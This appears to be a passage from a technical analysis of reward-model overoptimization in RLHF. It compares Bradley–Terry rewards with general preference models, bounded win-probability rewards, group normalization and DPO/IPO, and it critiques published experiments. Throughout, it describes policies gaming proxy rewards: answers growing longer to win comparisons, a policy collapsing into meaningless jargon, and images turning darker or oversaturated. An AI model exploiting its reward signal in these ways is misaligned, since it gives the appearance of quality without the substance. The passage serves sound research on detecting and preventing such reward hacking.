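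Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, also keep the Bradley–Terry formula but add a measure of confidence. Their network gives each response a utility and a confidence score. For two responses, these define a distribution over the chance that one beats the other. The average of that distribution is the Bradley–Terry probability, and the confidence scores determine how narrow it is. The network also reads example comparisons, so a user can change the standard of judgment without retraining. On the RM-Bench test, it judged 60.5% of pairs correctly with one example and 70.8% with 64, compared with 70.2% for a fixed Bradley–Terry model.

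Training penalizes distributions that differ from a uniform one. If the penalty has weight λ/N, the best fit to a single label gives the winner a probability of

(1 + N/λ)/(2 + N/λ).

For λ = 0.1, the limit is 92% with one example and 99% with eight, which corresponds to score gaps of 2.4 and 4.4. The limit controls only the size of the gap, although Hong and colleagues present it as a guarantee against overoptimization. In the earlier three-response example, one unlucky label gave a worthless response the highest score. The limit would make that response's lead finite, but best-of-n would still select it.

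Hong and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems. It scored 53.8% on the MATH500 test with their reward model, 51.4% with a Bradley–Terry model, and 50.4% when the reward came from checking the final answer. With a stronger penalty, the policy trained with their reward model scored 50.2%. Their reward model was given eight pairs of correct and incorrect example solutions, while the Bradley–Terry model was given none and used a different, larger network. Each score also has a standard error of about 2.2 points because the test has only 500 problems, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the preference formula.

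| Experiment | Change in training | Assumption about preferences | Gold quality against n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Predict each response's result separately | One score per response | One point, n = 500 |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues | Add attribute ratings | Bradley–Terry | Curve, n = 1 to 405 |
| Hong and colleagues | Add examples and penalize confidence | Bradley–Terry on average | No curve in the main text |

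### Accuracy of the General Preference Model

Zhang and colleagues, who designed the General Preference Model, made a closer comparison. They trained it and a Bradley–Terry model from the same starting networks on the same dataset of about 80,000 comparisons, then tested both on RewardBench. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model judged correctly.

| Network and model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
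|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, Bradley–Terry | 67.32 | 63.37 | 85.68 | 83.04 | 74.85 |
| 2 billion, general | 79.61 | 75.66 | 85.27 | 88.61 | 82.29 |
| 8 billion, Bradley–Terry | 88.55 | 85.75 | 91.49 | 96.47 | 90.56 |
| 8 billion, general | 93.58 | 87.50 | 91.08 | 95.44 | 91.90 |

The gain at 2 billion parameters is large, but it can't come from representing cycles in the test, because a cycle needs at least three responses and RewardBench mostly compares two responses to a prompt. A single score per response can reproduce any set of answers to such comparisons. The general model must have learned something from the training comparisons that carried over better to new pairs. It averaged 80.33 with two numbers per response, and the best version used six.

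The 8-billion-parameter result is less clear. Zhang and colleagues tried 16 versions of the general model at this size, varying the number of embedding dimensions, whether the embeddings had length 1, and whether the prompt set the weights. The versions' averages ranged from 90.18 to 91.90, and three fell below the Bradley–Terry model's 90.56. The 1.34-point lead in the table comes from the best version.

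On the artificial cycles described earlier, the general model got every test comparison right, while the Bradley–Terry model scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. A scalar model can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so three of the four Bradley–Terry results, all above 61%, were close to the maximum of 66.7%. This confirms that the general model can learn cycles from data, but it doesn't show what happens when a policy can exploit the model's mistakes.

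### Three rounds of policy training

Zhang and colleagues then used the two kinds of preference model to tune Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In each of three rounds, the policy wrote several responses to each prompt, the preference model compared them with one another, and training raised the probability of the responses that did well on average. They tried Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), which averages win probabilities, and their own General Preference Optimization (GPO), which averages preference scores (log-odds).

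The gold measure was AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a policy's answers with its own. The benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the policy would win if both answers were equally long. The untuned policy won 23.34% of comparisons, or 23.07% with length controlled. The next table shows the results after the third round, with the Bradley–Terry figure first in each cell and the general model's second.

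| Preference model size and method | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, SPPO | 42.12 / 45.61 | 40.01 / 36.06 | 2,136 / 2,498 |
| 2 billion, GPO | 44.20 / 48.25 | 42.21 / 37.74 | 2,151 / 2,582 |
| 8 billion, SPPO | 40.92 / 41.64 | 42.55 / 39.45 | 1,948 / 2,385 |
| 8 billion, GPO | 38.56 / 41.54 | 40.37 / 38.98 | 1,969 / 3,249 |

The paper labels the lengths as tokens, but they are more plausibly characters, which AlpacaEval normally counts. In all four pairs, the policy trained against the general model won more raw comparisons, wrote longer answers and had a lower length-controlled win rate. The pattern was the same with a second judge, GPT-4o mini, although the length-controlled difference for the last pair was only 0.12 points.

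The general model's lead over the Bradley–Terry model, averaged over the four pairs, developed over the earlier rounds as follows:

| Round | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.9 | +0.3 | +142 |
| 2 | +2.8 | −1.6 | +227 |
| 3 | +2.8 | −3.2 | +628 |

The raw lead stayed the same, but the difference in length more than quadrupled and the length-controlled lead became a deficit. This is consistent with length accounting for a growing share of the wins. It is a warning sign of exploitation, since both the preference model and the judge may favor long answers for reasons unrelated to quality.

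Zhang and colleagues offer a more favorable explanation. The general model may reward answers for covering several aspects of a question, and such answers are naturally longer. A length-controlled win rate can't rule this out, because it also penalizes answers whose extra text is useful. The 8-billion-parameter GPO run is harder to explain this way. Between the second and third rounds, the average length of its answers rose from 2,115 to 3,249, while its raw win rate fell from 42.80% to 41.54%. If the added text had been useful, the raw win rate should have risen.

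The Bradley–Terry run with the same method and size fell by a similar amount, from 40.11% to 38.56%, with almost no increase in length. Both declines are small enough to be noise on a benchmark of 805 prompts. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, the general model's policy fell from 8.13 to 7.54 in the third round, below the untuned policy's 8.03. The Bradley–Terry policy finished at 8.26. But *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) lists the same two settings at 8.03 for the general model and 7.87 for Bradley–Terry. Because these scores reverse the order, the MT-Bench drop is weak evidence of overoptimization.

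Zhang and colleagues also tried dividing part of the training objective by response length. After one round with the 2-billion-parameter models and GPT-4o mini as the judge, the length-controlled win rates were almost identical, at 45.55% for the general model and 45.51% for Bradley–Terry. But the change didn't shorten the answers, and both rates were well below the 55.66% and 53.15% that ordinary GPO reached after one round.

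Three rounds of training also don't guarantee equal optimization, because GPO changes a response's probability in proportion to its average score, and the two kinds of model may produce scores on different scales. The longer answers could come from a proxy that rewards length more, or from a policy that moved further. Comparing the policies at the same KL divergence would help distinguish these explanations.

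### Online reinforcement learning with several subspaces

The same kind of preference model led to shorter answers in experiments by Umer and colleagues. They started from the same policy and trained it on fresh responses at every step. Their baseline was group relative policy optimization (GRPO) with a Bradley–Terry reward. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, here eight, and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage determines how strongly training raises or lowers the response's probability.

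General Preference Reinforcement Learning (GPRL) replaces the reward with a General Preference Model that gives each response three pairs of numbers. Each pair is a subspace with its own comparison score. Within each subspace, GPRL averages a response's score against the rest of the group and divides by that subspace's standard deviation. It then adds the three results. A controller also monitors for signs that one subspace is dominating the others.

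With 8-billion-parameter preference models, GPRL reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.51% on AlpacaEval 2.0 after three epochs (passes through the prompts), while GRPO with Bradley–Terry reached 41.92%. The gap in raw win rates was smaller, 48.33% against 40.51%, because GPRL's answers were shorter and the length correction favored them. GPRL also led on MT-Bench, by 8.33 to 7.69, and on WildBench, a test built from real user requests, by 37.98 to 35.41.

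Besides using a richer preference model, GPRL changes how training combines the scores and adds a controller that can tighten the KL penalty. Its 14.59-point lead is therefore not strong evidence for richer preference models by itself. Umer and colleagues ran several versions that help separate these effects. All figures are length-controlled win rates after three epochs, except those in the last column.

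| Version | 2 billion | 8 billion | Length, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry with GRPO | 39.87 | 41.92 | 1,893 |
| One subspace | 39.92 | 44.21 | 1,738 |
| Three subspaces, shared normalization, controller on | 47.13 | 52.34 | 2,104 |
| Three subspaces, separate normalization, controller off | 47.13 | 52.84 | 1,742 |
| Three subspaces, separate normalization, controller on | 51.08 | 56.51 | 1,600 |

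At 8 billion parameters, going from one subspace to the full method adds 12.30 points. Separate normalization accounts for 4.17 of them and the controller for 3.67, each measured with the other in place. If these two effects add up, the extra subspaces contribute the remaining 4.5 points or so. The same calculation gives about 3.3 points at 2 billion parameters. The experiments don't include a version with three subspaces, shared normalization and no controller, which would measure this contribution directly.

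### Whether one subspace is a scalar reward

Umer and colleagues treat the version with one subspace as a scalar Bradley–Terry reward. But their embeddings have length 1, so a single pair of coordinates can't hold both a Bradley–Terry score and the constant it needs. The responses lie on a circle, like the three in the earlier example, and the preferences between them can form a cycle.

The policy nevertheless receives one number per response. If φ is a response's angle, its average score against the group is proportional to

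ρ·sin(φ̄ − φ),

where φ̄ is the direction of the group's average embedding and ρ is that average's length. For three evenly spaced responses, ρ is zero, so a perfect cycle gives the policy no reason to prefer any of them. When the responses are bunched within a small arc, the sine is nearly proportional to the angle and the model behaves much like an ordinary score with a limited range.

The one-subspace version is therefore a restricted general preference model whose output training converts into a scalar score relative to the current group. It beat GRPO with Bradley–Terry by 2.29 points at 8 billion parameters and by 0.05 points at 2 billion. An appendix reports 43.18% for Bradley–Terry at 8 billion, which would shrink the gap at that size to 1.03 points. In these runs, being able to represent a simple cycle and having a bounded relative score together made little difference. Gains were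 larger with more subspaces, which could learn separate qualities whether or not any preferences were cyclic.

### What normalization changes

Shared normalization comes closest to testing the preference score that the General Preference Model learned. In the main runs, all the subspaces started with equal weight. Dividing all their scores by the same number only rescales their sum, so the policy is still optimized for the learned score. Separate normalization gives a subspace whose scores vary little as much influence as one whose scores vary a lot.

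The two rules can rank responses differently. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 in one subspace and 0.05 in another, and a response scores 0.25 below the group average in the first and 0.05 above it in the second. Its fitted preference score is 0.20 below average. With separate normalization, the response gets −0.5 for the first subspace and +1 for the second, so its advantage is +0.5 and training makes it more likely.

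Overriding the fitted model in this way raised the length-controlled win rate by about 4 points at both sizes and cut the average length by roughly a fifth, probably because the subspace with the largest scores also tracked length. If so, the General Preference Model had learned its own length bias, and following the model less closely reduced the effect of that bias.

Umer and colleagues also prove that training with separate advantages can discourage a policy that improves one quality at the expense of the others, provided its weighted losses exceed its weighted gain. Suppose a response gains 1.5 on length and loses 1 on each of accuracy and tone, with equal weights. Its total is −0.5, so training discourages it. They contrast this with training on a scalar reward that scores the exploiting policy higher, which would always encourage that policy. But a scalar reward equal to the same weighted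 sum would also discourage it, and the policy update in GPRL uses exactly such a sum. The result therefore depends on the weights, not on whether the preferences have a cyclic part.

Adding subspaces also changes the strength of optimization. With one normalized score, advantages have a standard deviation of 1. With three added together, the standard deviation is about 1.7 if the subspaces are uncorrelated and 3 if they are perfectly correlated. The KL penalty started with the same coefficient, 0.01, in every version, so it was initially weaker relative to the advantages in the versions with three subspaces. This difference could help or hurt, and without results at equal KL divergence, its effect can't be separated from that of the richer model.

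### The fall without the controller

The controller measures each subspace's share of the variation in scores. It calculates the KL divergence between the current shares and those at the start of training, which the paper calls drift. When drift exceeds 0.2, the controller shifts weight away from subspaces whose shares have grown and multiplies the KL coefficient by 1.5. Running GPRL for five epochs with and without the controller gave these length-controlled win rates.

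| Preference model | Controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Off | 45.39 | 48.62 | 47.13 | 43.85 | 39.27 |
| 2 billion | On | 45.62 | 48.93 | 51.08 | 50.81 | 50.18 |
| 8 billion | Off | 49.74 | 55.92 | 52.84 | 51.46 | 47.82 |
| 8 billion | On | 49.83 | 53.96 | 56.51 | 56.84 | 56.47 |

Without the controller, both policies improved for two epochs and then got steadily worse. By the fifth epoch, they were 10.91 and 8.65 points behind the controlled runs. The General Preference Model can represent cyclic preferences, but it didn't prevent this familiar pattern of overoptimization, even with separate normalization.

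The controller nearly eliminated the fall, but the KL penalty may explain part of this. The coefficient can rise from 0.01 to 0.20 in eight updates, and after drift drops below the threshold it shrinks by only 1% per update, so returning to 0.01 takes about 300 updates. In the earlier ensemble experiments, a coefficient of 0.2 was enough to eliminate overoptimization with a single Bradley–Terry reward model, although the scores there had a different scale. A Bradley–Terry run with the same penalty schedule would show how much the reweighting contributes. The one-subspace version can't serve as this control because its only subspace always has a share of 100%, so drift is always zero and the controller never acts.

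At the end of the third epoch, the uncontrolled 8-billion-parameter run was already 3.67 points behind the controlled run, even though its drift of 0.11 was too low to trigger the controller. With the threshold doubled to 0.4, the controlled run still led by 2.78 points. Drift may have spiked briefly during training and triggered the controller, and the slow return of the KL coefficient would then have prolonged the effect. The tables can't confirm this because they give drift only at the end of a run, and the gaps could also be due to chance differences between runs.

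Stopping early would have captured most of the benefit at the larger size, because the uncontrolled run peaked at 55.92%, within a point of the controlled run's best result. Umer and colleagues say that GRPO with Bradley–Terry peaked before the third epoch and then declined, but their five-epoch table covers only GPRL. The headline 14.59-point gap therefore compares a controlled run near its peak with a Bradley–Terry run past its peak. The researchers also chose the number of subspaces and the drift threshold that scored best on AlpacaEval, but did not run a matching search for the baseline.

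### What a matched test would need

None of these comparisons uses a gold judge with known cycles. The best-of-n experiments used scalar gold models. A language model acting as a judge may have cyclic preferences, but AlpacaEval can't reveal them because it compares every policy with the same fixed set of answers. A win rate against one opponent ranks all policies in a single order, so using a general preference model to avoid a cycle doesn't improve the score.

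These experiments also don't show whether a general preference model's advantage grows with data, as it should if misspecification is the main problem, or whether the model does worse when labels are scarce. Sun and colleagues varied the number of labels, but both their models gave each response one score. Zhang and colleagues and Umer and colleagues trained general models for policy optimization but didn't vary the number of comparisons.

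A better experiment could use two gold judges, one with a single true score and one with cycles of known strength. Researchers would train a Bradley–Terry model and a general preference model from the same network, using datasets of several sizes labelled by each judge. They would then apply best-of-n to both models at the same values of n to match KL. The general model could rank candidates by their average win probability against a fixed sample from the base policy. For 1,000 candidates and a sample of 32, that takes 1,032 runs of a General Preference Model's network, or 32,000 runs of a network that reads both responses together.

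The gold measure would be a win rate, which doesn't require the Bradley–Terry assumption. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) shows that existing comparisons can identify a best-of-n policy's win rate without that assumption, as long as they determine the preference probabilities for the relevant pairs. This condition becomes harder to meet as n grows and selection favors rare responses, but a synthetic gold judge could label the selected responses directly.

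The experiment would also need some datasets drawn from a policy other than the base policy. With unlimited independent pairs from the base policy, the Bradley–Terry and general models select the same responses even when preferences are cyclic, so a test on such data could miss misspecification. If, on data from another policy, the Bradley–Terry curve kept falling under the cyclic judge however many labels the model had, while the general model's curve levelled off, that would suggest misspecification was the cause. If more labels flattened both curves, estimation error would be the better explanation.

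## Bounded and relative scores as a rival explanation

Replacing a Bradley–Terry reward with a preference model usually changes what the policy optimizes as well as how the model represents preferences. A Bradley–Terry score has no upper limit, while a win probability stays between 0 and 1. Many methods also compare each response with others from the same policy instead of with a fixed opponent. Bounding the score or comparing responses this way could reduce overoptimization even if every preference fits the Bradley–Terry formula.

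### What a ceiling does to the incentive

Suppose a response leads a reference response by 4 points, and the policy raises the lead to 8. The raw reward increases by another 4 points, but the predicted win probability rises only from 0.9820 to 0.9997. That is a gain of less than 0.02, whereas the first 4 points of lead added 0.48.

The ceiling matters most when the proxy badly overrates a response. In the earlier rare-class example, one response in a thousand has a gold value of −2 but a proxy score of 8. Tilting the policy on raw scores raised average gold quality to only 0.41 before quality fell. Replacing each score s with σ(s), the predicted win probability against a response that scores 0, leaves the proxy's ranking unchanged, including its mistakes. But average gold quality then peaks at about 1.30, when β is near 30, and doesn't fall back to 0.40 until β reaches 100.

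The bounded version uses larger values of β because its reward differences are smaller, but it also does better at equal divergence. The raw-score policy's gold quality peaks at 0.46 nats, while the bounded policy's has already reached 0.61 at 0.42 nats. The bounded policy does better because an ordinary response with a score of 3 has a 95% win probability, so the rare class can beat it by at most 5 percentage points. At the raw-score policy's peak, tilting multiplies the rare class's probability by a factor 16 times as large as the ordinary response's. At the bounded policy's peak, the factor is only 4 times as large.

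Best-of-n sampling gains nothing from this change, because σ preserves the ranking.

The ceiling also depends on a fixed opponent. Once a policy's responses score 5 points above the base policy's, a sixth point adds only 0.004 to the win probability against the base policy. But a response that scores 6 points above the base policy's beats one that scores 5 points above it 73% of the time. A policy trained against its own responses therefore still gains from raising its score, however high the score already is.

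### Reshaping a Bradley–Terry reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested the effect of a ceiling without changing the preference model. Their method, Preference as Reward, takes an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model and trains the policy on

average of σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)) over reference responses y_ref from the initial policy.

This is the Bradley–Terry model's prediction of how often y would beat the initial policy. They trained a 2-billion-parameter policy with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 UltraFeedback prompts. DeepSeek-V3 then compared the trained policy's responses with the initial policy's on AlpacaEval 2.0 and graded answers on MT-Bench.

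| Reward used in training | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 50.0 | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1 | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0 | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Preference as Reward | 70.8 | 1,207 | 5.06 |

With raw scores, the proxy reward kept rising while the policy collapsed. The policy answered one request for presentation slides with a meaningless string of aerospace and chip-design terms. Reshaping the reward prevented the collapse, even though the preference model was just as misspecified as before.

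Clipping probably failed because its limits follow the running mean, so the ceiling rises with the policy's scores. A fixed ceiling worked better. When Fu and colleagues capped the reward at 5, the win rate fell less, and lower ceilings helped more.

Part of the benefit may come from a stronger KL penalty. All the runs in the table used the same KL coefficient, so shrinking the reward made the penalty relatively stronger. The sigmoid shrinks every score gap by a factor of at least four, because its slope never exceeds 1/4. Rescaling by the minimum and maximum mainly shrinks the reward and keeps the score gaps in proportion, and it worked almost as well as the sigmoid. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 with raw scores also lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. But shrinkage doesn't explain the whole benefit, because in a second pass through the data the win rate declined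 with the rescaled reward and stayed high with Preference as Reward.

The position of the sigmoid matters too. Using σ(r) without subtracting a reference score did substantially worse, but one reference response was enough to work as well as ten. If typical responses score 3, the uncentered sigmoid starts with a slope of 0.05 instead of 0.25, so early improvements in the score add little to the policy's reward.

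Fu and colleagues also compared the reward model's predicted win probabilities with DeepSeek-V3's verdicts. The two agreed reasonably well up to about 80%, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points, and then diverged. The sigmoid doesn't correct this error, but it limits the reward left to gain in the unreliable range to 0.2, whereas raw scores can rise without limit.

Their theoretical explanation is that bounded rewards make training more stable. PPO relies on a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and large rewards are hard to predict. They prove that the variance of the total reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount on later rewards. With the value they used, γ = 0.999, the limit is a million, which is too loose to explain much about their runs.

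Further tests on HH-RLHF support the idea that the critic matters. Under PPO, training on raw scores collapsed with both Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, and Preference as Reward prevented the collapse in each case. Under GRPO, which has no critic, the gap between the two rewards was smaller. With Llama, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 on raw scores and ended near 0.62 with Preference as Reward. With Qwen3-4B, raw scores finished slightly ahead, at 0.84 against 0.81.

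GRPO's normalization is another possible explanation, because it cancels much of the sigmoid's flattening. If a group consists of two responses with leads of 5 and 6 points, subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives them advantages of −1 and +1, whether the reward is the raw score or the win probability.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does little to raise the win rate of the best checkpoint. It mostly keeps the policy near its peak for longer, and a preference model that reduced overoptimization would have the same effect. A study that compared raw Bradley–Terry scores with win probabilities from a general preference model could therefore easily attribute an improvement to the better-specified model when it came from using bounded and relative scores.

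### Win rates within a group

Normalizing scores within a group can also cause problems. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied image generators trained with GRPO and noticed that reward models often give similar images almost identical scores. Suppose four images score 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.03. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as for scores of 0, 10, 20 and 30. Wang, Li and colleagues call this an illusory advantage and consider it the underlying cause of reward hacking in these systems.

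To fix this, they compare every pair of images in the group with a pairwise preference model. Each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. They argue that this makes training less sensitive to small errors in the scores.

Win rates alone don't remove the magnification. If the preference model ranks the four images in the same order, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and normalizing these gives the same four advantages as before. Counting each comparison as a win or a loss turns a trivial lead into a full win even before normalization. To keep the effect of such a lead small, training would need to use win probabilities, such as σ(0.01) = 50.25% for a lead of 0.01, and not divide by the standard deviation.

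Win rates do limit the influence of an outlier. Suppose eight responses score 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 30. The table gives their normalized advantages.

| Response | From scores | From win rates |
|---|---|---|
| Highest, scoring 30 | 2.59 | 1.53 |
| Second, scoring 6 | −0.04 | 1.09 |
| Lowest, scoring 0 | −0.70 | −1.53 |

With scores, the outlier pulls the mean up so far that training slightly discourages the second-best response. Win rates reduce the damage if the proxy has overrated the outlier, but they discard useful information if the outlier really is that good. GRPO already limits the outlier's effect, since no advantage in a group of eight can exceed √7, or about 2.65.

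Wang, Li and colleagues tested the method on FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator. Their benchmark, UniGenBench, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether images match their prompts. GenEval is a separate test.

| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| Scores from UnifiedReward, a scalar model | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates computed from the same scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
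| Win rates from a pairwise model | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Training on UnifiedReward's scores made the images darker as the scores rose. Training on HPS, another scalar reward model, oversaturated the colors and lowered the UniGenBench score to 58.77, below the untrained generator's.

The third row is the useful control because it keeps the scalar model and its ranking but changes the form of the reward. This change noticeably reduced the darkening, but it accounts for only 0.70 of the 5.84 points between scores and pairwise win rates on UniGenBench. The other 5.14 points can't be credited to dropping the Bradley–Terry assumption, because the pairwise model, UnifiedReward-Think, may be a better judge. It is a different network with different training, and it reasons before it chooses. The experiment also has no judge with known cycles and doesn't compare the policies at equal KL divergence.

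In *From Absolute to Relative* (ICML 2026), Niu, He and colleagues report a similar pattern for text. They replace each response's score with its rank in the group, rescaled so that the best response gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Without ties, this equals the share of the other responses it beats. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO and tested it on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks.

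| Reward model | Trained on scores | Trained on ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8 billion | 72.88 | 73.64 |
| URM, 8 billion | 73.12 | 74.71 |
| New ranking model | Gives no scores | 81.33 |

Using ranks improved the result by 0.76 and 1.59 points with the two scalar models. The new ranking model, which processes four responses together and orders them, improved it far more. But that model had different training data, and it always outputs a consistent ranking, so it can't represent a cycle among the four responses. It could still benefit from processing them together.

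A control in the mathematics experiments shows how much the form of the reward can matter. Ordinary GRPO averaged 36.3% on four tests. A version that ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, but ordered equally correct answers at random, averaged 37.5%. Using the ranking model to order those answers raised the average only to 38.0%, so about 70% of the total improvement required no information from the ranking model.

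Bradley–Terry training pushes score gaps toward infinity only for pairs that annotators always judge the same way, although Niu and colleagues argue that it does so inevitably. They also prove that ranks have a variance of at most 0.25, but GRPO rescales every group to the same variance, so the benefit of ranks must come from their even spacing.

### Direct alignment without a reward model

DPO is the best known of the direct alignment methods, which skip the separate reward model. It solves the tilted-policy formula for the score:

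r(x, y) = τ·log(π(y given x)/π₀(y given x)) + a constant for each prompt.

Here τ = 1/β is the weight of the KL penalty. Putting this score into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss, −log σ(τ·h), where h is the winner's log ratio minus the loser's.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) to avoid the Bradley–Terry assumption. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives its objective as the policy's win probability against a fixed policy μ, minus τ times the KL divergence from the base policy. The ideal solution is the tilted policy with the win rate against μ as the reward. In practice, IPO minimizes

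(h − 1/(2τ))².

Dropping the Bradley–Terry assumption also caps the score being maximized. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains that DPO and IPO fit one general objective, which is to maximize the average of some function of the win probability, minus a KL penalty. Using the log-odds, which have no upper limit, gives DPO if the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Using the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1, gives IPO.

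Given unlimited labels on a single pair in which A beats B with probability p, DPO sets τ·h to the log-odds of p, while IPO sets it to p − 1/2.

| A's win probability | τ·h under DPO | τ·h under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 100% | No limit | 0.50 |

If A wins every comparison, DPO keeps lowering B's probability toward zero, however strong the KL penalty. IPO stops at a finite gap. If the base policy gives A and B equally often, IPO gives A 99.3% of the time with τ = 0.1 and 62% with τ = 1. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* attributes DPO's weakness partly to the lack of a reward model, since fitting one normally provides some regularization.

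Most datasets label each pair only once, so IPO uses the same target gap whether a pair is close or has a clear winner. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this pushes harder on close pairs and more gently on easy ones. The fixed target protects against extreme gaps, but it also makes IPO treat a near-tie like a clear win.

IPO and DPO rank responses identically when data is unlimited and pairs are drawn independently from μ. IPO tilts its policy toward responses with a higher win rate against μ, and Shirali and colleagues showed that DPO also orders responses by that win rate. The two methods differ only in how far apart they place the responses. In this ideal case, any difference between their curves comes from the shape of the objective, not from a better model of people's preferences.

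### Overoptimization curves for DPO and IPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured these curves on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven strengths of KL penalty, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. Besides DPO and IPO, they tested SLiC, whose loss is max(0, 1 − τ·h). This loss is zero once τ·h reaches 1, so SLiC stops widening the gap at that point but doesn't penalize larger gaps.

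All three methods showed the familiar pattern in which performance rises and then falls as KL divergence grows. With weak penalties, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse. IPO seemed less prone to this decline and moved less far from the base policy at the same penalty strength. At 6.9 billion parameters, it showed little or no overoptimization. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately under every method.

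IPO both drops the Bradley–Terry likelihood and pulls back gaps that have grown too wide. SLiC also drops the likelihood, but it performed similarly to DPO, so dropping it was not enough to prevent the fall. IPO's advantage more likely comes from pulling back wide gaps, which neither SLiC nor DPO does.

Rafailov and colleagues also fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve to the win rates. That curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in √KL, the form of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, fitted about as well. The data therefore can't distinguish the reinforcement learning curve from the best-of-n curve.

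They trace the decline to responses that the data don't cover. Suppose there are three possible responses, the base policy gives them equally often, and the dataset contains two comparisons between the first and second responses, with each winning once. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy gives those two equally often. The policy could give each of them half the time, or it could almost always give the third response, which no annotator has judged. IPO's loss allows the same outcome because it too depends only on the first two responses. In a small simulated task with a single comparison, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

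This example complicates the case for direct alignment. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe DPO as avoiding the assumption that a reward model generalizes to responses outside its training data, but the policy has to generalize to those responses instead.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes the problem as overfitting to the dataset, in contrast to reinforcement learning, where the policy explores responses that the reward model misjudges. But overfitting to repeated examples can't be the whole explanation, since many of the runs Rafailov and colleagues measured started to decline before the model had seen any comparison twice.

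Later methods reduce overoptimization while keeping DPO's basic approach:

- *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adjusts the KL penalty during training and reaches a better peak than DPO.
- *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) adds importance weights to DPO. On summarization, with a gold reward model as the judge, it showed no overoptimization under a weak KL penalty and stayed much closer to the base policy than other methods did.
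- Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, train several DPO-style policies on separate parts of the data and favor responses on which they agree. For problems small enough to list every response, they prove a guarantee that requires the data to cover only one good policy. The corresponding guarantees for DPO require coverage of every policy.

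These results suggest that coverage and the strength of optimization are major causes of overoptimization. They don't rule out additional harm from the Bradley–Terry assumption, because none of these methods tests a richer preference model under the same conditions.

### Controls for a fair comparison

A fair test would give both preference models the same bounded objective. For a fixed set of reference responses y_ref, researchers could train one policy on each of these rewards:

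| Reward for response y | Comparison it allows |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry score, r(y) | Baseline |
| Average of σ(r(y) − r(y_ref)) | With the baseline: the effect of the bounded transform |
| Average of the general model's P(y beats y_ref) | With the second reward: the effect of the preference model |

Using log-odds for both models wouldn't be equally fair. The General Preference Model's preference score is bounded, while a Bradley–Terry score can grow freely.

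The policies being compared also need the same opponent. A policy scored against the base policy has little reward left to gain as its win rate nears 100%, which doesn't happen to a policy scored against its own latest responses. Even two policies that are both scored against their own responses have different opponents after the first update. Scoring both policies against one saved set of reference responses for each prompt avoids this problem.

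Both runs should then normalize rewards in the same way, since dividing by a group's standard deviation can undo the effect of the ceiling. The choice of normalization can matter as much as the preference model, as it did when Umer and colleagues lost about 4 points of length-controlled win rate by normalizing all subspaces together. Researchers should also compare the policies at equal KL divergence, not just with equal KL coefficients.

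The best-of-n test proposed earlier avoids most of these difficulties, because it involves no normalization and the bounded transform leaves the Bradley–Terry ranking unchanged.

The SPPO runs described earlier are the closest existing reinforcement experiments to this design, because they used average win probabilities from both kinds of model. But each policy competed with its own responses, so the opponents differed between policies.
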